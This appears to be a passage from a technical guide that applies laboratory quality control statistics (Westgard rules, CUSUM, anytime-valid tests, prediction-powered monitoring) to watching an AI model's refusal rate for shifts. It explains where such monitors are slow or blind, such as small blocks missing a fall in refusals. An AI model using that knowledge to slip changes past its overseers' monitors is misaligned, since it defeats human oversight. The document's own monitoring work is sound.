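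Block sizes can be compared fairly only if they give the same number of false alarms per million outputs. Upper limits at 3 SD wouldn't achieve this. At a steady 4%, they would give about 15 false alarms with blocks of 200, 0.9 with blocks of 2,000 and 0.2 with blocks of 10,000, mainly because a million outputs contain 5,000 of the smallest blocks but only 100 of the largest.

The table instead uses the lowest alarm threshold that keeps false alarms to at most one per million outputs. For blocks of 200, the threshold is 20 refusals. The chance of reaching 20 at a true rate of 4% is 0.000175, which gives 0.88 false alarms over the 5,000 blocks in a million outputs. A threshold of 19 would give 2.4. Because refusals come in whole numbers, the false alarm rates are close but not identical. The average wait is the block size divided by the chance of an alarm in each block, assuming the change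 starts at the beginning of a block.

| Block size | Refusals that raise an alarm | False alarms per million outputs | Chance of alarm per block at 5% | Average outputs until alarm at 5% | Chance of alarm per block at 8% | Average outputs until alarm at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 0.88 | 0.27% | 75,000 | 18% | 1,120 |
| 2,000 | 107 | 0.93 | 25% | 8,000 | Over 99.9% | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 447 | 0.97 | 99.4% | 10,100 | Over 99.9% | 10,000 |

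Small blocks are very slow to detect the rise to 5%. For an assistant that produces 2,000 outputs a day, a chart with blocks of 200 would take more than five weeks, on average, to raise an alarm. Blocks of 2,000 would take about four days and blocks of 10,000 about five. Blocks of 200 detect the rise to 8% in a little over half a day, while blocks of 10,000 still take five days because the first block takes that long to fill.

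Blocks of 2,000 have the shortest average wait for the rise to 5%, but the wait is less predictable. About one time in ten, detection would take more than 16,000 outputs, whereas the first block of 10,000 almost always catches the change. For a smaller rise, to 4.5%, the largest blocks need about 18,000 outputs on average, compared with 50,000 for blocks of 2,000 and 258,000 for blocks of 200. An operator can therefore choose the block size to suit its allowable shift.

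Small blocks are even worse at detecting a fall in refusals. An unchanged assistant will produce a block of 200 with no refusals about 1.4 times per million outputs. If the operator accepts only one false alarm per million, a chart that judges each block of 200 separately can't raise an alarm even if the assistant stops refusing altogether.

Laboratories often recalculate the average after every result instead of waiting for a new block, which greatly reduces the delay in detecting large shifts. With a rolling block of 10,000 outputs, a jump in the refusal rate from 4% to 8% adds an average of 0.04 refusals to the count with each new output, so the count would climb from 400 to 447 after about 1,175 outputs. The threshold would have to be higher, because checking after every output gives the count more opportunities to cross it by chance. Even with a threshold of 470, the average count would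 reach it after 1,750 outputs.

Lim and colleagues tried several block sizes on their blood sugar data. With an upward error of 0.5 mmol/L, the median wait was 930 results for blocks of 100, 604 for blocks of 400 and 677 for blocks of 500. But they did not hold the false alarm rate equal, and blocks of 400 had about twice the rate of blocks of 100 and four times that of blocks of 500, which may partly explain their shorter wait.

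Larger blocks can also look better than they are in comparisons with other methods. Westgard (2021), in *Misleading Comparisons, Minimal Review, Mars Moving Average Paper*, criticized a study that claimed moving averages of control measurements outperform his control rules and gain power as blocks grow. A gain in power does not measure how many results the laboratory releases before the block is full.

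### Testing a chart with inserted errors

Before relying on a chart, a laboratory can test it on stored results with artificial errors. Loh and colleagues recommend reserving between a fifth and a half of the data for this test and using the rest to choose the settings. The laboratory first runs the chart on the reserved results in their original order, without added errors, and any alarm counts as false. In their example, a chart of 1,000 sodium results with a block size of 20 crosses its limits seven times, a false rejection rate of 0.7%.

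Next, the laboratory adds an error to every result from a chosen point onward and counts the results until the alarm. In the example, the error is 3 mmol/L, the allowable error for sodium. An error that starts after the 20th value on the chart takes 10 results to detect, and one that starts after the 40th takes 11. An error of the same size in the other direction takes 7. The laboratory repeats this from many starting points and averages the counts.

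Loh and colleagues stress that the error must be added before any truncation or transformation. Otherwise the test would not detect the problem van Rossum found with sodium, because the faulty results would already have passed the filter.

The average number of results needed to detect an error can hide a long worst case, so some laboratories also report the median and maximum. Lukić and Ignjatović's chart detected a 15% upward error in creatinine after a median of 86 results, but the slowest detection took 360, or about three days at 121 tests a day.

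An operator could test a refusal chart in the same way. To simulate a rise from 4% to 5%, it would take stored outputs in their original order and, from a random point onward, replace one in 96 non-refusals with a refusal. For a rise to 8%, it would replace one in 24. The replacements should be real refusal texts that go through the filter and the judge, because changing the labels afterwards would test only the arithmetic.

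Scattering the refusals evenly is a simplification, since a real fault might affect only one subject or build up over weeks. Duan and colleagues similarly note that simulated laboratory errors usually start at full size, while real ones may grow slowly.

### Recent comparisons of algorithms

*Comparison of EWMA, MA, and MQ Under a Unified PBRTQC Framework* (Zhaxi, Ma and colleagues, January 2026) compared a moving average, an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) and a moving quantile, which charts a chosen percentile of each block. The researchers used 7,000 results for each of six thyroid and clotting tests, half to choose settings and half to check them, and inserted errors of 10% to 90% in both directions. The methods differed most on thyroid-stimulating hormone, whose levels vary widely. The EWMA had a sensitivity of 77% and a median delay of 5 to 7 results, while the other two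 had a sensitivity of about 55% and delays of 30 to 40. False positive rates were around 0.2% for all three.

The reported delays are too short, because an EWMA alarm required five results in a row beyond the limits but the team dated it to the first of the five. Some delays therefore came out as zero.

The team also appears to have inserted the errors after transforming the data, contrary to Loh and colleagues' advice. For the three clotting tests, the transformation was roughly 1 − 1/x. A clotting time of 12 seconds becomes 0.917, and adding 10% gives 1.008, which no clotting time could produce. If the team did insert the errors at that stage, the EWMA's perfect sensitivity on those tests is weak evidence of how well it would detect a real fault.

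*Comparative study on the quality control effectiveness of AI-PBRTQC and traditional PBRTQC* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2024) used real faults to compare EWMA truncation limits from a Box–Cox method with limits chosen by AI software. The researchers ran the EWMAs on six tests at a laboratory in Xi'an and judged them against nine real events, such as a change of reagent. The software's limits gave the best result on every test. For albumin with λ = 0.05, they had a detection rate of 91% and no false positives, while the Box–Cox limits had a detection rate of 44% and a false positive rate of 17%.

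The weight λ mattered as much as the truncation limits. When λ was 0.03, the software's albumin chart detected nothing, while the Box–Cox version had a detection rate of 69%. The study had only one or two events per test, and its detection rates are shares of alarms, not of events. The AI version also used proprietary alarm rules, so its truncation limits may not be the only reason it performed well.

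Newer methods predict each result from what the laboratory knows about the patient, such as age and diagnosis, and chart the difference between the predicted and actual results. In May 2026, *A Comparative Study of the Clinical Laboratory Quality Control Performance of AI-PBRTQC* compared a neural network of this kind with the traditional method on tumor markers, holding the false alarm rate at 0.1% for both. For the marker CEA, the network needed 32% to 81% fewer results to detect an error, depending on the error's type and size. Only four of the eight differences were statistically significant.

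Duan and colleagues warn that a machine-learning model trained to recognize sudden errors may miss a slow drift, whereas a simple moving average eventually crosses its control limit. When Zhaxi and colleagues replaced their sudden errors with gradual ones, their three simple methods lost only a little sensitivity on some of the tests.

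## Multirule charts and what each rule adds

James Westgard and three colleagues proposed in 1981 using several limits at once to ease the trade-off between 2 SD and 3 SD limits. Their multirule chart is an ordinary Levey-Jennings chart that raises an alarm when the results break any one of several rules. In *"Westgard Rules" and Multirules*, Westgard explains the idea with a story he admits isn't entirely true. In it, he tells his daughter she will be in trouble if she stays out once past three o'clock, twice past two or four times past one.

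An operator can apply the same rules to a chart of refusal rates, but the published error rates come from simulations of laboratory controls. Some of the assumptions in those simulations don't hold for live outputs.

### The rules and their order

In most of the names, the first number is how many results the rule looks at and the second is the limit in SD.

| Rule | Raises an alarm when | Error it is supposed to indicate |
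|---|---|---|
| 1-3s | One result is more than 3 SD from the mean | Random |
| 2-2s | Two results in a row are more than 2 SD from the mean, on the same side | Systematic |
| R-4s | One result is more than 2 SD above the mean and another more than 2 SD below | Random |
| 4-1s | Four results in a row are more than 1 SD from the mean, on the same side | Systematic |
| 10x | Ten results in a row are on the same side of the mean | Systematic |

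The original scheme uses 1-2s as a warning. If every control is within 2 SD, staff release the patients' results without further checks. If one is outside, they check the current run (the batch of tests that goes with those controls) against 1-3s, 2-2s and R-4s. Then they check earlier runs for violations of 2-2s, 4-1s and 10x. If neither check finds a violation, they release the results. Otherwise they hold the results back, use the broken rule as a clue to the fault, fix it and measure the controls again. Westgard explains that the counts then restart because earlier measurements no longer describe the repaired analyzer.

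The warning saved people working with graph paper from checking five rules for every point. It also got laboratories out of the habit of rejecting runs at 2 SD, which rejects 9% of good runs with two controls and 14% with three. In *When it is time to wean yourself off warning rules?*, Sten Westgard (2025) argues that software has made the warning pointless. One laboratory he describes measures over 900 controls a day and reviews about 100 warnings.

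Dropping the warning also changes which runs fail. In one of James Westgard's worked examples, four cholesterol controls in a row are more than 1 SD above the mean, but none in the latest run is beyond 2 SD. Staff following the original scheme would release the results, while a computer applying 4-1s directly would reject the run.

### A worked series of refusal rates

Suppose the assistant's daily refusal rate has a mean of 4.0% and an SD of 0.5 percentage points. On day 8, a new line in the system prompt raises the true rate to 5%, a shift of 2 SD. The table shows when each rule first raises an alarm, assuming nobody responds to earlier alarms.

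| Day | Refusal rate | SD from the mean | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2% | +0.4 | |
| 2 | 3.6% | −0.8 | |
| 3 | 5.1% | +2.2 | Warning only |
| 4 | 3.9% | −0.2 | |
| 5 | 5.2% | +2.4 | Warning only |
| 6 | 2.9% | −2.2 | R-4s, with day 5 |
| 7 | 4.1% | +0.2 | |
| 8 | 4.6% | +1.2 | |
| 9 | 4.7% | +1.4 | |
| 10 | 4.6% | +1.2 | |
| 11 | 4.8% | +1.6 | 4-1s, days 8 to 11 |
| 12 | 5.1% | +2.2 | Warning, which leads the original scheme to 4-1s |
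| 13 | 5.2% | +2.4 | 2-2s, with day 12 |
| 14 | 4.9% | +1.8 | |
| 15 | 5.6% | +3.2 | 1-3s |
| 16 | 4.7% | +1.4 | 10x, days 7 to 16 |

The alarm on day 6 is false. After the real change, software applying all five rules raises an alarm on day 11, and a person following the original scheme raises one on day 12. A chart with only 3 SD limits doesn't raise one until day 15.

Westgard applies R-4s only to controls within the same run. The example has only one rate a day, so it has no such pair and compares consecutive days instead.

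### How much each rule contributes

One invented series can't show how the rules perform on average. In *An Analysis of Multirules for Monitoring Assay Quality Control*, Walker, Pearson and Schmidt (2020) simulated a million measurements of a single control for each size of shift, adding the rules one at a time. They applied R-4s to consecutive results, as in the example above.

| Rules in use | No shift | 1 SD shift | 2 SD shift | 3 SD shift |
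|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-3s | 0.27% | 2.28% | 15.84% | 50.01% |
| 1-3s, 2-2s | 0.36% | 3.82% | 24.04% | 58.62% |
| 1-3s, 2-2s, 4-1s | 0.46% | 6.02% | 28.90% | 59.26% |
| 1-3s, 2-2s, 4-1s, 10x | 0.55% | 7.69% | 29.12% | 59.26% |
| All five | 0.63% | 7.71% | 29.13% | 59.26% |

The percentages appear to be alarms per measurement, with the counts restarting after each alarm. At a shift of 5 SD, practically every result is on the same side of the mean, and 10x alone has a rate of exactly 10%, or one alarm for every ten measurements. If so, 1 divided by the rate is the average run length, the average number of checks until an alarm. On a daily chart, 1-3s alone would take about six days to detect a 2 SD shift and would raise a false alarm about once a year. All five rules together would take three or four days and would raise a false alarm about every five months.

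Nearly all of the improvement at 2 SD comes from 2-2s and 4-1s. Adding 10x and R-4s raises detection by less than a quarter of a percentage point, while false alarms rise from 0.46% to 0.63%. Walker and colleagues therefore suggest using fewer rules.

The case against R-4s is stronger than the case against 10x. For a 1 SD shift, adding 10x cuts the average wait for an alarm from about 17 days to 13. That would help an operator who wants to catch a rise in refusals from 4% to 4.5%. For an operator who can tolerate a larger shift, the extra alarms are a nuisance. Walker and colleagues likewise note that in a laboratory where a 1 SD shift is harmless, the 7.71% in the table is in effect a false rejection rate.

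R-4s is meant to detect random error, but it adds little there either. If the spread of the daily rates doubles while the mean stays at 4%, about 13% of points will fall outside the old 3 SD limits. Adding R-4s raises the alarm rate by less than 2 percentage points, and adding 2-2s instead raises it just as much, because two outlying points are as likely to fall on the same side as on opposite sides.

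The type of rule broken is therefore weak evidence of the type of error. In the simulation, 84% of the alarms for a 3 SD systematic shift came from the 1-3s rule, which laboratories take as a sign of random error. An operator who dismissed a single day beyond 3 SD as a passing glitch could easily be ignoring a lasting change.

### Several rules or one limit

Adding rules raises both detection and false alarms, so a fair comparison needs a single rule with the same false rejection rate. For normally distributed points, a rule with limits at 2.83 SD matches the first three rules' combined false rejection rate of 0.46%. It would detect a 2 SD shift 20% of the time, against 29% for the three rules. For a 3 SD shift the figures are 57% and 59%, and for a 4 SD shift the single rule detects slightly more, 88% against 86%.

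Schmidt, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *Precision quality control*, found a similar pattern with a more realistic model. Their simulated analyzer had a 0.5% to 5% chance of shifting after each batch of 100 samples, by up to 6 SD in either direction, and could shift again before anyone noticed. An error counted as missed only if it was larger than the allowable error. For the same risk of missed errors, the Westgard rules gave slightly fewer false alarms than a single limit when the allowable error was below about 3 SD, but this advantage was gone by 4 SD. The model assumes that all shift sizes are equally likely, and Schmidt and colleagues caution that the result may not hold under other assumptions.

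An AI operator may therefore be able to use larger blocks instead of extra rules. With an SD of 0.5 percentage points, an allowable shift of 1 point is only 2 SD, so a multirule chart helps. In blocks of 10,000 independent outputs, the SD is about 0.2 points, so the same shift is 5 SD and a single limit is enough. An assistant that produces 10,000 outputs a day could plot one such block daily.

Westgard, who invented the multirules, says he never intended them for more than four to six control measurements, and that the 1981 paper recommended charts of the mean and range for larger numbers. He makes this point in a dispute with researchers who claimed that moving averages outperform his rules. They replied in a *Letter to the Editor* that their critics had misunderstood block size.

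Defenders of multirules no longer recommend every rule for every test. Sten Westgard would use only the 1-3s rule for a method whose allowable error, after subtracting any bias, is 6 SD. He would add rules as that margin shrinks and use the full set at 3 SD. He estimates that each extra rule causes about 1% more false rejections. The increase was about 0.1% in the single-control simulation by Walker and colleagues, but Westgard's figure is for laboratories that measure at least two controls at a time.

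In a hospital trial, Cristelli, Occhipinti and colleagues (2025, *Implementation of new Westgard rules suggested by the Westgard Advisor software*) applied larger sets of rules to tests for five blood proteins over two months. Precision and bias did not improve overall. Staff also found the 8x, 10x and 12x rules hard to follow. These rules flag 8, 10 or 12 consecutive results on the same side of the mean, and such runs were quite common.

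Westgard and Bayat, in *Reply to Christelli et al*, objected that the trial had measured the wrong thing. They argued that control rules can't prevent errors and should be judged by how well they detect them. For one of the proteins, they calculated that adding the 4-1s and 10x rules would raise detection of important errors from 15% to 69% and false rejections from 1% to 3%. Their objection is sound, but it doesn't explain the long runs of results on one side of the mean. Some may have been real shifts, since the laboratory changed reagent batches during the trial. Long runs are also common when each result partly depends on the one before.

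### When the points are not independent

The simulated rates assume that points are normally distributed and independent of each other. Refusal rates from small blocks are not normally distributed. With blocks of 200 outputs and a true rate of 4%, the upper 3 SD limit raises false alarms more than twice as often as it would under a normal distribution, and the lower limit is below zero. Blocks of 2,000 largely solve this problem. For charts of proportions, *Rule Evaluation*, the documentation for a statistics program, recommends only a limit rule and a rule for nine points in a row on one side.

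Dependence is harder to remove. If the correlation between one day's refusal rate and the next is 0.5, two neighboring days fall on the same side of the mean two-thirds of the time instead of half. The chance that a given ten days in a row all fall on one side rises from about 1 in 500 to about 1 in 30, even though nothing has changed.

The 1-3s rule is less vulnerable, because correlation between neighboring points doesn't make any one point more likely to be extreme. But this holds only if the SD is calculated from the full spread of the points. Charts of individual values often estimate it from the differences between neighboring points, which correlation makes smaller. With that estimate and a correlation of 0.5, limits meant to be at 3 SD would be at about 2.1 SD, and the false alarm rate would rise from 0.27% to 3.4%. SAS's *Autocorrelation in Process Data* shows a chemical process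 chart whose limits look too tight because the measurements are correlated.

Bower (2020), in *Run Rules with Autocorrelated Data for Continued Process Verification*, measured how autocorrelation affects the false alarm rate of a set of rules used in drug manufacturing. The set includes the 3 SD limit and a rule for nine points in a row on one side of the center line. In simulations of a billion points each, the false alarm rate rose from 0.87% for independent points to 2.30% at a correlation of 0.5.

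Real laboratory data can produce far more false alarms than expected. Winkel and Zhang (2005), in *The Effect of Uncertainty Components Such as Recalibration on the Performance*, examined four to five months of daily controls from an analyzer with no sign of a malfunction. On ordinary charts, 5.64% of the values fell outside the 3 SD limits, about 20 times the expected rate. On charts of exponentially weighted averages, the share outside the limits was 29.1%. Much of the excess came from small jumps in the mean after recalibrations and changes of materials. When the researchers calculated new limits after each of these events, the shares fell to 0.44% and 0.7%.

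An AI operator could likewise calculate new limits after every change to the system prompt or the weights. But if the change itself raises refusals from 4% to 6%, the new chart will use 6% as its baseline. Before accepting a new baseline, the operator has to check that it differs from the old one by no more than the allowable shift.

Westgard QC's *FAQ's about Multirule QC* similarly suggests that a laboratory can apply the 4-1s and 10x rules when it opens a new batch of reagent, then turn them off once it has judged any small shift to be harmless.

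Rolling averages are one source of dependence in charts of live outputs. If the operator recalculates the average of a 2,000-output block after every output, ten averages in a row have 1,991 outputs in common. They will nearly always be on the same side of the mean, so the 10x rule will be broken most of the time. *Rule Evaluation* recommends only the limit rule for exponentially weighted averages and cumulative sums because their successive values are also correlated.

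The other source is the daily cycle in traffic. Suppose refusals run at 3.7% for twelve hours of the day and 4.3% for the other twelve because different people are using the assistant. With 1,000 outputs an hour, chance variation mostly hides the cycle on an hourly chart. With 100,000 an hour, the SD due to chance is only 0.06 percentage points, and the chart will break 10x twice a day even though nothing is wrong. More traffic makes this problem worse because it reduces the chance variation but not the cycle.

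Calculating the SD from hourly rates that include the cycle would stop most false alarms from 1-3s but not those from 10x. It would also make the limits too wide to detect small changes. In *What we get rong about Westgard Rules*, Sten Westgard (2025) warns laboratories that limits taken from a manufacturer's range can similarly turn 1-3s into what is effectively a 1-6s rule.

### Repairing the rules

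The simplest fix is to chart separate blocks, so that no output counts toward two points. If each block covers a whole day, the daily cycle also averages out. But each point takes longer to collect, and differences between weekdays and weekends remain.

A second option is to predict each point and chart the residual, the difference between the actual and predicted values. The prediction can come from the usual rate for that hour and day, which removes the cycle. If neighboring points are still correlated, the operator can also use the previous point:

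e_t = (x_t − μ) − ρ(x_(t−1) − μ),

where x_t is the latest rate, μ the mean and ρ the correlation between neighboring points. If this model fits, the residuals are independent and the published rates apply again when nothing has changed.

But charting residuals makes lasting shifts harder to detect. With ρ = 0.5, a 2 SD shift moves the first residual by 2.3 of the residuals' own SD, which gives 1-3s about a 24% chance of detecting it. From the next point on, the prediction already includes half of the shift, so the residuals are off by only 1.15 SD and the chance falls to about 3% per point. The run rules are more useful here because the residuals still tend to stay on one side of the center line.

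The operator can instead leave the points as they are and change the limits. Weiß, Steuer and colleagues (2017), in *Guaranteed Conditional ARL Performance in the Presence of Autocorrelation*, showed how to do this for a chart with a single pair of limits. They estimated the mean, the SD and the correlation from a reference period, generated 1,000 artificial series with the same properties, and used them to work out how much to widen the limits, aiming to keep the risk of too many false alarms to 10%. With a correlation of 0.8 and only 100 reference points, the actual risk was 16%, and with 500 points it was 11.5%. A version that ignored the correlation had a risk of 35% with 100 points.

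To estimate the false alarm rate for a full set of rules, an operator could build artificial histories by drawing whole weeks at random from stored outputs, which preserves the cycles and most of the clustering. The operator could then run every rule on these histories and widen the limits or lengthen the runs until the rate is acceptable. At a correlation of 0.5, for example, a run on one side of the mean would have to last about 18 points to be as rare as a run of ten independent points.

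## Balancing false alarms against missed changes

A rule's power function shows how the rule trades false alarms against missed changes. For each size of change, the function gives the probability that a single check raises an alarm.

For the 1-3s rule, the function follows from the normal distribution. Suppose the mean has shifted by δ SD, so that readings scatter around δ instead of 0, with an SD of 1. A reading crosses the upper limit if it lands more than 3 − δ above the new mean, and the lower limit if it lands more than 3 + δ below it. The probability of an alarm is therefore

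P(δ) = Φ(δ − 3) + Φ(−δ − 3),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. The formula gives 0.27% with no shift, 2.3% at 1 SD and 15.9% at 2 SD, in line with the simulated rates in the previous section.

Laboratories usually plot this probability, P(δ), while industry commonly uses the average run length, the average number of checks until an alarm, as Westgard QC's *FAQ's about Power Function and Critical-Error Graphs* notes. If the checks are independent, the average run length is 1/P(δ), which is 370 checks with no shift, 44 with a shift of 1 SD and 6 with a shift of 2 SD.

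Individual run lengths vary widely around these averages. When nothing is wrong, half of all charts with 3 SD limits raise a false alarm within 257 checks, and one in ten does so within 39. One chart in ten takes 100 checks or more to detect a 1 SD shift. In the simulation by Walker and colleagues, the gap between false alarms from the full set of Westgard rules ranged from almost nothing to about 1,500 checks.

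### Adding up small deviations

A 3 SD limit uses only the latest point. The cumulative sum chart (CUSUM), which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, also uses the earlier ones. It keeps two running totals, one for each direction:

C⁺_t = max(0, C⁺_(t−1) + y_t − k)

C⁻_t = max(0, C⁻_(t−1) − y_t − k),

where y_t is the latest reading's distance from the usual mean in SD. The chart raises an alarm when either total exceeds a limit h. Subtracting k at every step pulls the totals back to zero while the mean is stable. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of lecture slides, recommends setting k to half the shift that the chart should detect. For that shift, the chart then has the shortest average delay of any chart with the same average time between false alarms.

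In the previous section's invented series of daily refusal rates, the true rate rose from 4% to 5% on day 8. With k = 0.5, the upper total reached 2.9 on day 5 after two high readings by chance, but fell back to zero by day 7. It then climbed through 0.7, 1.6, 2.3 and 3.4 to 5.1 on day 12, crossing a limit of 5. The five Westgard rules detected the change on day 11 but also raised a false alarm on day 6. The 3 SD limit did not detect the change until day 15.

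The chart also gives a rough date for the change. The total last left zero on day 8, so the operator can start by looking at what changed that day. The average rate since then, 4.76%, estimates the new level.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives average run lengths for the 3 SD limit and for a CUSUM with h = 5. The table also includes the standard values for a CUSUM with h = 4, which has nearly the same false alarm rate as the full set of Westgard rules.

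| Shift | 3 SD limit | All five Westgard rules | CUSUM, h = 4 | CUSUM, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 159 | 168 | 465 |
| 1 SD | 44 | 13 | 8.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 SD | 6.3 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 SD | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

On a daily chart, a CUSUM with h = 4 would detect a rise in refusals from 4% to 4.5% in about 8 days, compared with 13 for the Westgard rules. The two are equally fast for a 2 SD shift, and the rules are slightly faster for a 3 SD shift. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* notes that people often run a CUSUM and a 3 SD limit side by side for this reason. An exponentially weighted average with λ = 0.2 performs almost the same as the CUSUM with h = 5. Walker and colleagues report that some statisticians prefer either method to multirules, but that clinical laboratories rarely use them.

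After a repair, the operator can start both totals at h/2 instead of zero to detect a failed repair sooner. With h = 5, this cuts the average delay in detecting a 1 SD shift from 10.4 checks to 6.4. The average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 checks to 430.

Refusals can be tracked one output at a time instead of in blocks. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* (Hubig, Lack and Mansmann, 2020) uses a CUSUM for yes-or-no outcomes to track complications and delays in Bavarian hospitals. Each bad outcome adds ln(c_A/c_0) to a running total, and each good one adds ln((1 − c_A)/(1 − c_0)), which is negative. c_0 is the usual rate of bad outcomes and c_A is the smallest unacceptable rate. If refusals are the bad outcomes, with c_0 = 4% and c_A = 5%, each refusal adds 0.223 and any other output subtracts 0.0105.

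If outputs are independent and the limit allows one false alarm per million, this chart needs about 5,000 outputs on average to detect a rise to 5% and about 800 to detect a rise to 8%. In the earlier comparison, the best block sizes for these rises needed 8,000 and 1,120 outputs respectively, and no single block size was best for both.

Hubig and colleagues doubted that clinicians could choose a sensible average run length, because run lengths are so skewed. They instead based the alarm limit on the probability of a false alarm within a year. For a 1% risk, they simulated 100,000 years of unchanged care, recorded the highest chart total in each year, and set the limit that only 1% of those years exceeded. An operator could do the same with stored outputs. Most of the hospital charts still had little chance of detecting a decline, especially in small hospitals, which averaged seven relevant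 cases a year.

### Two hundred charts at once

Suppose the operator charts 200 measures and checks each one every hour, or 4,800 checks a day. A false alarm rate of 0.27% per check would produce about 13 false alarms a day, and the full Westgard set's rate of 0.63% would produce about 30.

If one measure really changes each week and the charts always detect it, the 3 SD limits produce 91 false alarms for each real one, so about 1% of alarms are real. With the full set of rules, about 0.5% are real. Better detection can't help much, because this example already assumes that the charts detect every change. The share of real alarms would rise only if the operator cut false alarms or more real changes occurred.

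The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable number of false alarms among all the checks. Allowing one false alarm a week over 33,600 checks gives a rate of 0.003% per check, which puts the limits at 4.18 SD. A single limit then detects changes very slowly, but a CUSUM with the same false alarm rate is slowed much less.

| Rule on each of 200 hourly charts | False alarms in total | Average delay, 2 SD shift | Average delay, 1 SD shift |
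|---|---|---|---|
| 3 SD limit | 13 a day | 6 hours | 44 hours |
| 4.18 SD limit | 1 a week | 68 hours | 8 weeks |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 9.3 | 1 a week | 7 hours | 19 hours |

The CUSUM does so well because raising h lengthens the time between false alarms exponentially but the detection delay only linearly. These figures assume independent, normally distributed points. Correlation between hours would produce more false alarms, as it does with run rules.

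An operator can also limit the share of alarms that are false, rather than the number of false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks the p-values from one round of checks from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with i × q/m, where m is the number of measures and q is the acceptable share. With 200 measures and q = 10%, a single changed measure needs a p-value below 0.0005 to raise an alarm, but if 40 measures change together, the largest of their p-values can be as high as 0.02. The procedure therefore suits a model update that shifts many measures at once, but helps little with a fault that affects only one.

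### Checking after every output

Dividing the allowed false alarms among checks is hard when the operator checks continuously, because the number of checks isn't fixed in advance. Repeating an ordinary test at every check raises too many false alarms. Li ran a standard test with a 5% error rate after every new score on the stored items used to check a judge model. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

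A method is anytime-valid if the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen figure however often someone looks. One way to build such a test is to treat the evidence as winnings from a series of bets. Start with $1, and multiply it by 1.25 after each refusal and by 0.95/0.96 after any other output. If the refusal rate is 4%, the bet is fair, since

0.04 × 1.25 + 0.96 × (0.95/0.96) = 1.

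Ville's inequality (1939) then limits the chance that the winnings ever reach $100 to 1 in 100. In general, an alarm threshold of 1/α keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm to at most α. If the refusal rate is 5% from the start, the winnings reach $100 after about 3,900 outputs on average.

Li used a more flexible version, in which the size of each bet depends on past results. On the same stored items, this version raised a false alarm in 3% of unchanged runs. On one dataset, it detected a real but subtle change of judge in 97% of runs, compared with 8% for a method related to the CUSUM with a limit calibrated on unchanged runs. Both methods detected a larger artificial change in at least 97% of runs, but the betting method was faster.

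The logarithms of the multipliers, 0.223 and −0.0105, are exactly the steps in the CUSUM for refusals, but the CUSUM's total can't fall below zero. Without that floor, losses accumulate during a long period with no change. After 100,000 outputs at a 4% refusal rate, a test with these fixed bets would typically need another 97,000 to detect a rise to 5%. The CUSUM avoids this delay, but it will eventually raise a false alarm. An operator who wants the stricter guarantee can start a new series of bets every day and divide the permitted false alarm probability among the series.

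The same guarantee is possible when people label only a few outputs. Prediction-powered monitoring takes the judge's rate on a large sample and corrects it with a small sample that both the judge and people have labeled:

estimated rate = judge's rate on the large sample + (people's rate − judge's rate on the small sample).

Suppose the judge labels 6.0% of 100,000 outputs as refusals. In a separate set of 1,000 outputs, the judge labels 5.8% as refusals and people label 4.3%. The corrected estimate is 6.0% + (4.3% − 5.8%) = 4.5%. A poor judge makes this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Because people label new outputs in every batch, the correction also adapts when the judge changes.

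*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor on a small language model that answered exam questions. At each step, the monitor received 1 answer with a true label and 15 without. Harder questions began at step 200, and the average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, while a monitor that used only the true labels did so at 530. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the average alarm came at step 450.

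Even the shortest of these delays is long, partly because the monitor tracks the average error rate since it started. A monitor that tracked refusals this way would respond very slowly to a change after a long stable period. If refusals stayed at 4% for 100 weeks and then rose to 6%, the overall average would take another 100 weeks to reach 5%. An operator would need to restart the average regularly or use only recent outputs.

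GLIDE's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for a software library, shows a similar delay. In its simulation, people review 20 of 100 conversations each week for hallucinations, and the permitted hallucination rate is 30%. When the true rate stays at 28%, computing a new confidence interval each week leads to four false alarms in 50 weeks, while the anytime-valid monitor raises none. In a second run, the true rate starts to climb after week 15. The monitor raises an alarm in week 38, after the rate has been over 30% for about 20 weeks and has reached roughly 55%. The tutorial's settings allow a 30% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a stricter setting would have delayed the alarm further.

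More labels would help. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) also notes that one of the library's faster methods is valid only if each batch contains enough labels for its estimate to be roughly normally distributed. Twenty labels a week wouldn't be enough for refusals, since at a rate of 4% they would usually include one refusal or none.

Operators can also accept a weaker guarantee against false alarms. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a monitor that checks a model's work step by step and can use either the strict threshold of 1/α or one calibrated on past examples. The calibrated threshold can detect much more, but calibrating on an unlucky set of examples may produce too many false alarms.

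### When every change is significant

Laboratories and small hospitals have few results to work with, but a large AI service has so many outputs that even very small changes can raise alarms. With a million outputs a day and a refusal rate of 4%, the daily rate varies by chance with an SD of only 0.02 percentage points. The 3 SD limits are then 3.94% and 4.06%, and if the underlying rate rises to 4.1%, there will be an alarm on 98% of days. Ordinary variation in what users ask could easily cause a change that small.

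*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that a warning system should allow constant checking and ignore harmless changes. To ignore harmless changes, Zhang and colleagues' test raises an alarm only when the evidence shows that errors have risen by more than a tolerated amount. For refusals, the tolerated amount is the allowable shift.

Laboratories derive theirs from the total allowable error. In the formula that Westgard QC gives, the largest acceptable shift, in SD, is

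(total allowable error − bias)/SD − 1.65.

Suppose cholesterol results are allowed to be wrong by up to 20 mg/dL, and the analyzer has no bias and an SD of 4 mg/dL. The largest acceptable shift is 20/4 − 1.65 = 3.35 SD, or 13.4 mg/dL, because 5% of results would then be wrong by more than 20 mg/dL.

The operator of an AI model has to choose an allowable shift. If it is 1 percentage point, a rise in refusals from 4% to 5% is just acceptable. The operator could set the alarm threshold low enough to catch nearly every rise of that size, or high enough that a rise of exactly that size almost never triggers an alarm. The choice of threshold matters less as the number of outputs grows.

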